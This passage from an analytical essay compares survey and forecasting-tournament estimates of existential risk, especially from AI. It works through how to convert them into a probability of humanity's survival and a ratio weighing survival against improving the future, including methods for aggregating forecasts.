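The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. They may have been thinking of other causes, and the medians for separate risks don't have to add up to the median for the total. But anyone using the superforecasters' estimate of *S* would have to choose between two figures that differ by about a factor of two.

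Respondents also disagreed enormously, which the medians don't show. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, forecasts for extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format in which people give them. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. The two versions also included different example probabilities, so the format may not explain the whole difference. One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had considered views. But nobody tested this, and even a much weaker effect could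 change a forecast of 0.38% by a factor of ten.

### Why months of discussion changed few minds

*The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, points out that the two groups should have been able to converge on good predictions but didn't in most categories. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, despite financial incentives to do so.

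They find this puzzling if participants were carefully updating on evidence, but less so if participants were looking for support for their existing beliefs and knew that nobody would soon prove them wrong. Two findings fit the second explanation. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate does suggest a bias, but the pattern in the forecasts could also arise without one, because someone who expects the danger to come from much more capable systems would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

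Some participants blamed the format. In the discussion of the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Most of his dozen or so teammates had anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted to set up calls to explore disagreements properly and doubted that a comment thread was enough. In addition, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end.

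After the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens was about a tenth of what it had been, while the biorisk experts' median had risen slightly, so the groups ended further apart. But only 7 of the 14 biorisk experts who completed the first survey completed the second, so the change in their median may only reflect who dropped out, not a change in anyone's opinion.

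In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, and had them spend eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

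The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would narrow their disagreement. One of the best they found would be expected to reduce the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. They disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about when something might go wrong. In the formula for the value of the future, trouble after 2100 doesn't affect *S* but lowers *q*, the chance that humanity lasts once it has survived the century. Two people can therefore give very different estimates of *S* and still be almost equally worried about humanity's long-run prospects.

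### How the forecasts have done so far

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (counting each version separately) had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends.

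AI progress surprised both groups, especially the superforecasters. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
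| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. This helps explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall even though the experts did better on AI.

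The superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress is only limited evidence that their figure for extinction from AI is also too low, because their views on timing don't seem to be the main reason for that figure. Expecting slower progress does lower the estimate, since it leaves less time before 2100 for anything to go wrong. But in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose only from 0.225% to 1% when they were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. That was still below the AI experts' median of 2% without the assumption, which rose to 6% with it.

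Even the rise to 1% is hard to interpret. Hadshar presents these figures as the risk of extinction from AI, but the later question was how likely human extinction is if AGI has arrived, with no cause specified. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause had already been 1% in the main tournament. If they took the new question literally, the assumption that AGI has arrived may hardly have changed their estimate of the total risk.

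We also can't use participants' accuracy about 2024 to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to believe. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their forecasts of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero, so the most accurate participants were about as worried as everyone else. However, few of the settled questions were about AI, and accuracy on those could be a better guide to whose forecasts of long-run AI risk to trust than accuracy on questions about the price of hydrogen.

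### A chain of questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, an online platform that combines its users' forecasts, breaks the risk into steps in its *Ragnarök Question Series*. Forecasters first estimate the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years. They then estimate how likely each cause is to be responsible for the catastrophe, and how likely a catastrophe with that cause is to become a near-extinction, in which the population falls by at least 95% within 25 years.

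For AI, the estimates were:

- a 30% chance of a catastrophe by 2100
- a 37% chance that AI is the cause if there is one
- a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe becomes a near-extinction

Multiplying the three figures gives 0.30 × 0.37 × 0.45, or about 5%. They are not all from the same date and none is recent, so the result illustrates the method better than it measures current opinion. Repeating the calculation for each cause and adding the results gives the total risk. For "other risks", the Metaculus questions give 0.30 × 0.206 × 0.239, or about 1.5%, although only 30 people had answered them.

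Breaking a problem down like this can help people notice steps they would otherwise skip, but a weak estimate at any step affects the whole result. The 45% figure came from 241 forecasters on Metaculus, and the middle half of their answers ran from 13% to 86%. With the other two steps unchanged, that range gives a risk from AI of between 1.4% and 9.5%. The choice of average also matters. On a question in Tamay's series about whether a climate disaster would become a near-extinction, the median answer was 1.0% and the mean was 6.6%.

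According to a later update of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Metaculus's estimate of the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was about 5% in March 2026. AI accounted for about three percentage points of that.

Metaculus users gave a much lower estimate when they forecast extinction directly. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compares a direct forecast of 0.3% with the result of the Ragnarök questions at the time, which was 12.16% using the community's forecasts and 3.66% using Metaculus's own aggregation. These forecasts can be consistent, although the piece describes them as seemingly contradictory. If 95% of humanity died, about 400 million people would still be alive, roughly as many as lived in the late Middle Ages. The figures fit together if only 2.5% of near-extinctions, or 8% on Metaculus's own figure, end in full extinction. Estimating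 *S* then requires judging whether the survivors could rebuild a civilisation with a good future.

### Why nobody can win by predicting extinction

Forecasting platforms reward people for being right, but this doesn't work for extinction. Under the Brier score, a forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between her forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For ordinary events, she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes. But if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The outcome is therefore 0 whenever forecasts are scored, and a forecast of *p* gets a penalty of *p*². A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% and says so gets a penalty of 0.01, while one who writes 0% gets none. Bets have the same problem, since someone who bet on extinction could never collect.

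Forecasts are only slightly more likely to be scored after near-extinction, because survivors would have more urgent priorities. Even if all goes well, Metaculus won't settle the last AI question until 2101, when most of today's forecasters will be dead. This doesn't prove that Metaculus forecasters shade their estimates downwards, and many may just report what they think. But they have no scoring incentive to be careful about the outcome that matters most here.

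*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock 2022) proposes solving this problem by measuring other things that go with good judgement. Its main method is reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used for its later dates. Forecasters predict what other forecasters will say, so the organisers can reward them as soon as the forecasts are in. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues 2021) tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. People randomly assigned to predict each other's forecasts were as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the events themselves, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

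In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. If the measure identifies good long-range forecasters, the risk is lower than the median for either full group suggests.

That condition is doubtful, partly because the expert figure comes from only five people. Hadshar also points out that both groups were equally good at predicting the experts' answers, and that the superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. This community is fairly small and has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Since superforecasters with low estimates made up much of the tournament,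 someone with a low estimate would tend to score well even if she knew nothing more about the risk. Reciprocal scoring can reward careful thought, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

### What existential-risk specialists think

The specialists' estimates are much higher. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI, surveyed people who worked on the long-term effects of AI. He contacted staff at several organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and received 44 responses. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical research on AI safety, and how likely this was because of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The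 median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second. The mean for the second was 40%.

This wording is unusually close to the subject of the Better Futures essays because it concerns lost value rather than deaths. But it combines *S* and *F*. Someone could answer 30% because she expects extinction, or because she expects AI systems to leave humanity with a pleasant future worth a tenth of what was possible. One reader wasn't sure whether "drastically" referred to the share of value lost or to the absolute amount, which could be astronomical even if the share was tiny. Bensinger replied that he meant the share. He thought that losing a single galaxy wouldn't be an existential catastrophe, but that losing 10% of all reachable galaxies clearly would. On a linear view, a future that made perfect use of the other 90% would have a value of 0.9, which Moorhouse and MacAskill would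 call near-best even though Bensinger would call it a catastrophe.

Answers from Bensinger's colleagues at MIRI account for only part of the high estimates. Only five MIRI staff answered, with a median of 70% on the second question. Among people who named a different employer, the median was still 26%, though the mean fell to 28%. Bensinger suggested that some respondents might also have known his views and given answers they thought he would like.

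The format of the questions may also have mattered. Another survey of similar organisations at around the same time, with 75 respondents, asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI and got a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. These answers were lower than those in Bensinger's survey, even though the question covered a broader event that included deliberate misuse of AI. Respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look more normal, whereas Bensinger let people write any number. The second survey also reached a wider range of organisations and had hardly any respondents from MIRI.

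A more recent survey took place in February 2026, before a small summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. AI Impacts found a median of 10% when it asked AI researchers in 2024 about a similar outcome caused by AI.

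The organisers asked for one probability covering both extinction and disempowerment, but several respondents separated the two in their comments. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, but said disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count it as disempowerment if AI systems ran the world but people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Others took disempowerment to mean that few or no human values would survive. On the first two readings, some of the 25% covers futures that could be very valuable, so it can't all be subtracted from *S*.

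These fears don't fully explain the respondents' priorities. On a scale from −2 (spend much less) to +2 (spend much more), they averaged +0.51 for work to make surviving futures better and −0.14 for preventing takeover by misaligned AI. Preventing takeover already receives far more attention, so respondents may have been judging which work is more neglected rather than which problem is larger.

Toby Ord's estimate is the best known, although it is only one person's judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He put the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, from nuclear war at one in a thousand, and from natural pandemics at one in ten thousand. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes the one in six as the chance of human extinction by 2100. But Ord defines an existential catastrophe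 as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can happen even if people survive, and his period ends in about 2120.

As Hadshar notes, Ord and the superforecasters give very different absolute figures. They also disagree about some of the ratios between AI, nuclear war and natural risks, although Hadshar says they agree. Both put the risk from nuclear war at roughly ten times the risk from natural causes or somewhat more, but Ord thinks AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think it is about five times as dangerous. They also rank some risks differently. Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is 33 times as likely as nuclear war to destroy humanity's potential, whereas the superforecasters think nuclear war is about seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction.

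### Which group to believe

The best argument for the superforecasters' estimates is that, in earlier tournaments, they turned uncertain evidence into accurate probabilities. As outsiders, they may also be less prone to groupthink than people who have spent years in a field. Clancy leans towards their estimates for these questions and regards the tournament's forecasts as the best anyone could feasibly produce.

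But that record covers questions about the next two years or so, mostly on politics and economics, where similar events have happened before. There is little evidence that the skill carries over to AI, distant dates or unprecedented events. Many superforecasters were also new to the subject. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* suggests that people with very low estimates of AI risk may not understand the problem of aligning AI. It cites a supporting account by Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, but acknowledges that this view may be biased. The results on AI benchmarks are better evidence that the superforecasters were missing something, but that evidence is about how fast AI would improve, not how dangerous it would be.

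The specialists have had longer to consider the arguments, including the reasons why a risk might be smaller than it looks. But they are a self-selected group, because people who conclude that AI might kill everyone have a strong reason to work on the problem, and those who disagree usually work on something else.

Suppose 1,000 equally thoughtful people examine the arguments, and 900 conclude that the risk is 1% while 100 conclude that it is 25%. If half of the worried people go to work in the field but only 2% of the others do, the field will have 50 people who say 25% and 18 who say 1%. A survey of the field would find a median of 25%, even though 90% of the people who examined the arguments think the risk is 1%. The specialists could still be right, because this selection happens whether the arguments are good or bad. But their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among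 people chosen at random.

Selection also affected the tournament's experts. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruists, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The organisers had advertised on a forum for effective altruists, in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, and asked interested people about their views on existential risk. One commenter on the results suggested that spending months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is normal for a superforecaster but strange for a professor. The experts who agreed to it may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The LEAP results fit this explanation. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 12%, while the experts on the 2026 panel gave only 10% even if AI progress is rapid. But the two panels answered different questions at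 different times, so selection may not explain the difference.

The summit survey has the same problem to a greater degree, because the organisers invited people for their work on existential risk. One critic said the guests mostly shared a particular set of views and represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. He added that many had read memos arguing for some of the priorities that proved popular in the survey. An organiser agreed that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic implied, partly because many people had probably answered before reading the memos.

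Some skilled forecasters are also worried about AI. In 2022, 13 members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. That is far above the superforecasters' 2.13% for a catastrophe from AI, although a takeover might not kill a tenth of humanity, the threshold for a catastrophe. The gap suggests that forecasting skill alone doesn't explain the tournament's low figures. But Samotsvety's members, like the specialists, chose to study AI risk, so their estimate may be high for the same reason.

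## Turning survey answers into a chance of survival

*S* is the chance that nothing this century, from any cause, locks humanity into a future worth almost nothing. None of the surveys asked for exactly that, so even after we decide which group to believe, we can't get *S* by subtracting its answer from 100%. To convert an answer, we need to check its event, condition, period and cause against those for the chance of failure, 1 − *S*, which are in the first row of the table.

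| Question | Event | Condition | Period | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What 1 − *S* requires | Future worth within 0.001 of zero | None | By 2100 | Any |
| AI Impacts, five outcomes | "Extremely bad" impact, such as extinction | HLMI exists | No limit | HLMI |
| AI Impacts, direct questions | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | No limit, or 100 years | AI |
| Persuasion tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left | None | By 2100 | Any, or one named cause |
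| LEAP panel, 2026 | Death of over a tenth of humanity | Slow or rapid AI progress | By 2100 | Any, or AI |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Future worth drastically less than it could have been | None | No limit | AI |
| Summit survey, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | By 2100 | Any |

### The event

Estimating *S* from extinction risk alone makes it too high if other catastrophes also pose a substantial risk. Suppose there is a 3% chance of extinction and a further 5% chance of a permanent regime that leaves people alive but makes the future almost worthless. Subtracting only the extinction risk gives an *S* of 0.97, but the correct value is 0.92. If *F* is 0.1, this correction lowers the scale ratio from 291 to about 104.

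A disempowerment figure can make *S* too low, because a future that humans don't control may still have some value. Suppose survey respondents give a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, and three of those ten percentage points are futures worth 0.02. Counting those three points as survival raises *S* from 0.90 to 0.93, lowers *F* from 0.1 to about 0.097, and raises the scale ratio from 81 to about 123.

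Some respondents may not think disempowerment is bad. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested this to explain answers that seemed inconsistent. If AI systems ran the world well, the future could be better than the average surviving one, which would raise *F*.

Questions about lost value are the hardest to convert. The survey of 75 specialists, from around 2021, counted a future as an existential catastrophe if humanity survived but used AI so badly that it fell permanently and drastically short of its potential. Part of the 10% median may therefore come from futures worth 0.05 or 0.1, which belong in *F*. Subtracting the whole 10% from *S* and then using a low *F* would count the same loss twice.

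### The condition, the period and the cause

Researchers answered the five-outcome question on the assumption that HLMI will exist, so we have to multiply their answers by the chance that it does. The direct questions about extinction didn't include that assumption. A researcher might answer 10% because she thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. She has already multiplied by the chance that HLMI arrives, and doing it again would wrongly give 5%.

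Respondents may also allow for how governments will react. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* thought that some optimistic forecasters must be expecting governments to ban or restrict the technology. Their answers need no correction for this, since *S* is the chance of survival on the path we are actually on. But a low estimate of the risk isn't evidence that regulation is unnecessary, because the estimate may already assume regulation.

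The period a question covers matters more in some surveys than in others. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the mean answer for the next 100 years was less than two percentage points below the mean with no time limit. That difference has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. The 75 specialists gave a median of 10% with no time limit and 5% for the next 50 years, so their figure for 2100 should be between 5% and 10%.

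Finally, a figure for AI risk alone leaves out nuclear war, pandemics and everything else that could end or ruin civilisation. Unless those other risks are zero, *S* is lower than an estimate based only on AI risk.

### Converting one figure

The median researcher in 2023 gave a 5% chance that HLMI would have an extremely bad long-run impact. Turning this into *S* takes four steps:

1. **Event.** Assume that "extremely bad" means a future of near-zero value. The risk given HLMI is then 5%.
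2. **Condition.** Assume an 80% chance that HLMI arrives by 2100, and that less capable AI causes no existential catastrophe. The risk from AI is then 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%.
3. **Period.** Assume that if HLMI arrives this century and ruins the future, it does so by 2100. The risk stays at 4%.
4. **Cause.** Assume a 2% risk from everything else, independent of the risk from AI.

The result is

*S* = (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.94

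With *F* at 0.1, the scale ratio is about 143. If we had simply subtracted 5% from 100%, it would have been 171.

The 80% in the second step is based on the 2023 survey, in which researchers collectively gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A constant chance of about 2.8% a year fits both figures fairly well and implies an 89% chance by 2100. But respondents were asked to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". If there is a 10% chance of a war or other disaster that prevents HLMI this century, the 89% falls to 80%.

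*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a higher figure for its less demanding version of HLMI, with a median forecast of a 90% chance by 2075. The question about occupations points to a much lower figure, because researchers in the 2024 survey didn't expect a 50% chance of full automation until 2098, according to Portfolio. Using 50% instead of 80% in the second step raises the scale ratio from 143 to 193.

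The 2% for other causes is even less certain. In the persuasion tournament, the experts' median for extinction was 6% from any cause and 3% from AI, which leaves about 3% for everything else. The superforecasters' medians leave about 0.6%. These are only rough guides, because medians don't subtract exactly and the figures leave out catastrophes short of extinction. Using 3% in the last step gives a scale ratio of 122, and using 0.6% gives 188. The conversion therefore depends about as much on the risk from other causes, which no survey of AI researchers provides, as on when HLMI arrives.

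### Median, mean or pooled odds

The mean answer to the same question was 9%. If HLMI is certain to arrive this century and AI is the only danger, using the mean instead of the median lowers the scale ratio from 171 to 91.

Whether the mean or the median is better depends on why the researchers disagree. Suppose one says 1% and another says 17%, and we think each is equally likely to understand the problem correctly. Our own probability should then be the mean, 9%. But if the highest answers come mostly from people who misread the question or typed a number carelessly, the mean gives those answers too much weight and the median is safer.

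We could also pool the odds. To do this, we convert each person's probability *p* into odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), and take the geometric mean:

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

We then convert the pooled odds back into a probability. Pooling this way makes sense if people have the same information and make errors that multiply or divide the true odds by similar amounts. It also handles new evidence well, because evidence that doubles everyone's odds doubles the pooled odds too.

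Hanania gives the quartiles of the December 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%. If we treat these as three people's answers, their odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1/3. The geometric mean of these odds is about 0.072, which is a probability of 6.7%. The median answer is 10% and the mean is 12%, so pooling the odds gives the lowest risk. With *F* at 0.1, the scale ratio is 125 using the pooled odds, 81 using the median and 66 using the mean.

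Pooling fails when anyone answers 0%, as many AI researchers do. That person's odds are zero, which makes the product of everyone's odds zero, even if everyone else answers 50%. We have to replace the zero with a small number, and the result depends heavily on which one. The table shows this for the earlier example of five researchers who answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 30%.

| Method | Risk | Scale ratio when *F* is 0.1 |
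|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.2% | 89 |
| Median | 5% | 171 |
| Pooled odds, replacing 0% with 0.1% | 2.9% | 297 |
| Pooled odds, replacing 0% with one in a million | 0.75% | 1,185 |

A researcher who writes 0% may mean that the risk is one in a thousand, one in a million or not worth thinking about. Pooling the odds is a poor method for these surveys because the result depends on which of these the researcher meant, a distinction they probably never considered. The mean and the median are both defensible, so it is best to calculate *S* with each.

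Whichever we choose, we should average the probabilities before calculating the scale ratio, because averaging the ratios gives far too much weight to the more optimistic estimate. If a 1% risk and a 17% risk are equally likely to be right, the ratios are 891 and 44, which average about 467. But at the average risk of 9%, the expected gain from guaranteeing survival is 0.09 × 0.1, or 0.009, and the expected gain from perfecting the surviving futures is 0.91 × 0.9, or 0.819, so the ratio is 91.

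We might also want to give more weight to researchers who have thought more about the subject. On the direct questions about extinction, those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. But Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about the subject more because they are already worried.

The breakdown of answers to the five-outcome question doesn't help, because its figures conflict. In one table, 71% of people who had thought more gave the worst outcome a probability above 10%, but in another, the median for people who had thought more is 5%. If the two tables describe the same people, at least one must be wrong.

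Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive involve similar choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a probability curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The estimated chance of HLMI by 2100 therefore depends partly on how analysts process the answers.

### How the ratio responds to each input

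The next table keeps *F* at 0.1 and uses risk figures from across the surveys. It treats each figure as if it were exactly 1 − *S*, to show the effect of changing only that number.

| Risk | Where the figure comes from | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from perfecting surviving futures | Scale ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Superforecasters' median for extinction | 0.001 | 0.891 | 891 |
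| 5% | AI researchers' median for an extremely bad outcome, 2023 | 0.005 | 0.855 | 171 |
| 9% | AI researchers' mean for the same outcome | 0.009 | 0.819 | 91 |
| 16% | AI researchers' mean for extinction or disempowerment, 2023 | 0.016 | 0.756 | 47 |
| 30% | Bensinger's median for lost value from AI | 0.030 | 0.630 | 21 |

The ratio at the top is about 42 times the one at the bottom, mostly because the gain from guaranteeing survival is 30 times as large at a risk of 30% as at 1%. The gain from perfecting the surviving futures falls by less than a third over that range.

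Now suppose that we know *S* is 0.95 and vary *F* instead.

| *F* | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from perfecting surviving futures | Scale ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.7125 | 57 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.855 | 171 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.9405 | 1,881 |

The ratio rises 99-fold, although *S* hasn't changed. The surveys inform only *S*, and *F* can change the ratio at least as much, so even a perfect survey of the risk would leave most of the uncertainty in place. If all the experts agreed that the risk was exactly 5%, someone who thinks *F* is 0.5 and someone who thinks it is 0.01 would still disagree about the ratio by a factor of 99.

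### Why "extremely good" can't supply *F*

The five-outcome question covers good futures as well as bad ones, but it doesn't offer a reliable way to estimate *F*, because an "extremely good" outcome could still be far from a best feasible future. The question's example of such an outcome, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), is rapid growth in human flourishing, and flourishing could grow quickly for fifty years and then stop at a small fraction of what was possible.

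We could try to get around this by assigning a value to each answer ourselves. The mean probabilities in 2023 were 23%, 29%, 21% and 18% for the four answers better than "extremely bad". *F* is conditional on survival, so we divide each probability by their total, 91%. On an easygoing view, the four kinds of future might be worth 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which would make *F* about 0.53. On a linear view, all four might be worth about 0.0001, so *F* would also be about 0.0001.

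With *S* at 0.91, the scale ratio is about 9 on the easygoing view and about 100,000 on the linear one. Both calculations use the same answers from researchers, so the difference comes entirely from the values we assigned, which the survey didn't ask about.

### A survey question that could

To estimate *F*, a survey would have to ask how likely each kind of surviving future is and, separately, how good it is. It could describe a few futures and ask respondents to divide 100% between them, assuming that humanity survives. For each future, it could then ask:

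*Suppose humanity could have this future for certain, or take a gamble. The gamble leads to a best feasible future with probability p, and otherwise to a painless end for humanity several centuries from now. What is the lowest p at which the gamble would be at least as good?*

The answer is the future's value on the scale from 0 to 1. One respondent's answers might look like this:

| Surviving future | Probability | Value | Contribution to *F* |
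|---|---|---|---|
| Near-best future | 5% | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Common-sense utopia | 25% | 0.40 | 0.1000 |
| World much like today's | 50% | 0.05 | 0.0250 |
| Permanent dictatorship | 20% | 0.01 | 0.0020 |

We don't need a gamble to estimate the value of the near-best future, because that value is between 0.9 and 1 by definition. This respondent's *F* is about 0.17, so with *S* at 0.95 her scale ratio is about 90.

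The survey should also test whether the scale fits each respondent's moral view. Suppose a respondent thinks common-sense utopia for certain is as good as a 40% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. If her view satisfies independence, she should also think that a 10% chance of the utopia is as good as a 4% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise in both cases. If she clearly prefers one of these, her answers partly reflect how she feels about risk, and we can't treat 0.4 as the value of the utopia.

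Futures worse than extinction need a different gamble, between the bad future and a best feasible one. The survey could ask what chance *r* of the bad future would make this gamble exactly as good as extinction. The value of the bad future is then −(1 − *r*)/*r*. For example, someone who would accept a risk of up to 20% values the bad future at −4.

Small probabilities would be hard to report here too. Someone with a linear view might need to write a *p* of 10^-22 for common-sense utopia, and few people can tell whether they mean that or 10^-10. The survey could have half the respondents answer in percentages and the other half in odds, with the same examples in both versions, to see how much the format changes the answers.

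It would also make sense to ask different people about the two parts. Forecasters and AI researchers may know something about which futures are likely, but they have no special expertise in how good those futures would be. Moral philosophers have thought more about the gambles, but they disagree, and a survey can't show which of them is right. Researchers could combine the forecasters' probabilities with each philosopher's values in turn and publish the full range of *F*, instead of averaging the philosophers' values into one figure.

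## How much weight the extreme ratios deserve

Anyone uncertain about both *S* and *F* will end up with several scale ratios, some enormous. MacAskill says in a footnote that if we give the more extreme ratios a meaningful probability, the expected ratio might be larger than our median estimate. That is true, but it isn't a good reason to think flourishing is an even larger problem than the median suggests, because averaging ratios gives too much weight to optimistic estimates of survival, as it did with the survey figures. A better measure can be far below the median.

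### Averaging the ratios or averaging the gains

Forethought judges the scale ratio to be on the order of 100 but doesn't show a calculation. We can check this against its three pairs of *S* and *F*, (0.65, 0.5), (0.95, 0.05) and (0.99, 0.01), which have ratios of about 1.9, 361 and 9,801. If the pairs are equally likely, the median ratio is 361 and the mean is about 3,388.

Now average the gains instead. Perfecting the surviving futures gains 0.325, 0.9025 or 0.9801, depending on which pair is right, and guaranteeing survival gains 0.175, 0.0025 or 0.0001. The ratio of the expected gains is

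(0.325 + 0.9025 + 0.9801) / (0.175 + 0.0025 + 0.0001) = 2.2076 / 0.1776 ≈ 12.4

We can compare the totals directly because dividing both by three to get the averages, 0.736 and 0.059, leaves the ratio unchanged.

The mean of 3,388 comes almost entirely from the third pair. Perfecting the future gains only about three times as much in that pair as in the first, but guaranteeing survival gains 1/1,750 as much. The third ratio is huge mainly because guaranteeing survival gains almost nothing, so the mean mostly reflects a case in which it hardly matters whether we work on survival.

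Suppose we can fund only one of two projects. The first removes 1% of the risk of not surviving, and the second removes 0.01% of the value lost to poor futures. The first has an expected gain of 0.0006, eight times the second's 0.00007. Yet a ratio of 3,388 would make the second project about 34 times as good as the first, and even the median ratio would make it 3.6 times as good. The second project is better in two of the three cases, but by less than 0.0001 each time, while the first is better by 0.0017 in the remaining case.

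The mean ratio also depends on which problem is the numerator. The mean ratio of flourishing to survival is 3,388, but the mean ratio of survival to flourishing is 0.18, which seems to make flourishing only about 5.5 times as large a problem. The ratio of expected gains gives the same comparison whichever problem is the numerator.

Health economists face the same choice when they estimate a treatment's cost per unit of health. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, compare the mean of the possible ratios with the ratio of mean cost to mean effect. They conclude that the ratio of means follows from the foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis, while the mean of the ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices.

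Averaging *S* and *F* separately also gives the wrong answer here. The averages are about 0.863 and 0.187, which give a scale ratio of about 27. As in the example of well-run and badly-run worlds, averaging separately leaves out the link between the two factors. This time survival is least likely where it is most valuable, so guaranteeing survival gains more than the averages imply.

The estimate of 100 could still be right, but it requires confidence that the first pair is wrong. If we split the remaining probability equally between the other two, the ratio of expected gains reaches 100 only if the first pair's probability is below about 4.5%. Forethought leans towards the higher end of its range, so it may be that confident. Someone who gives a one in five chance to *S* = 0.65 and *F* = 0.5 should use a ratio of about 23.

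### What we hold fixed

When we added the gains, we assumed that a best feasible future is worth the same amount in all three cases. We could assume instead that an average surviving future is worth the same amount in each. To do this, we divide both gains in each case by *F*:

| *S* | *F* | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from perfecting surviving futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
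| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 18.05 |
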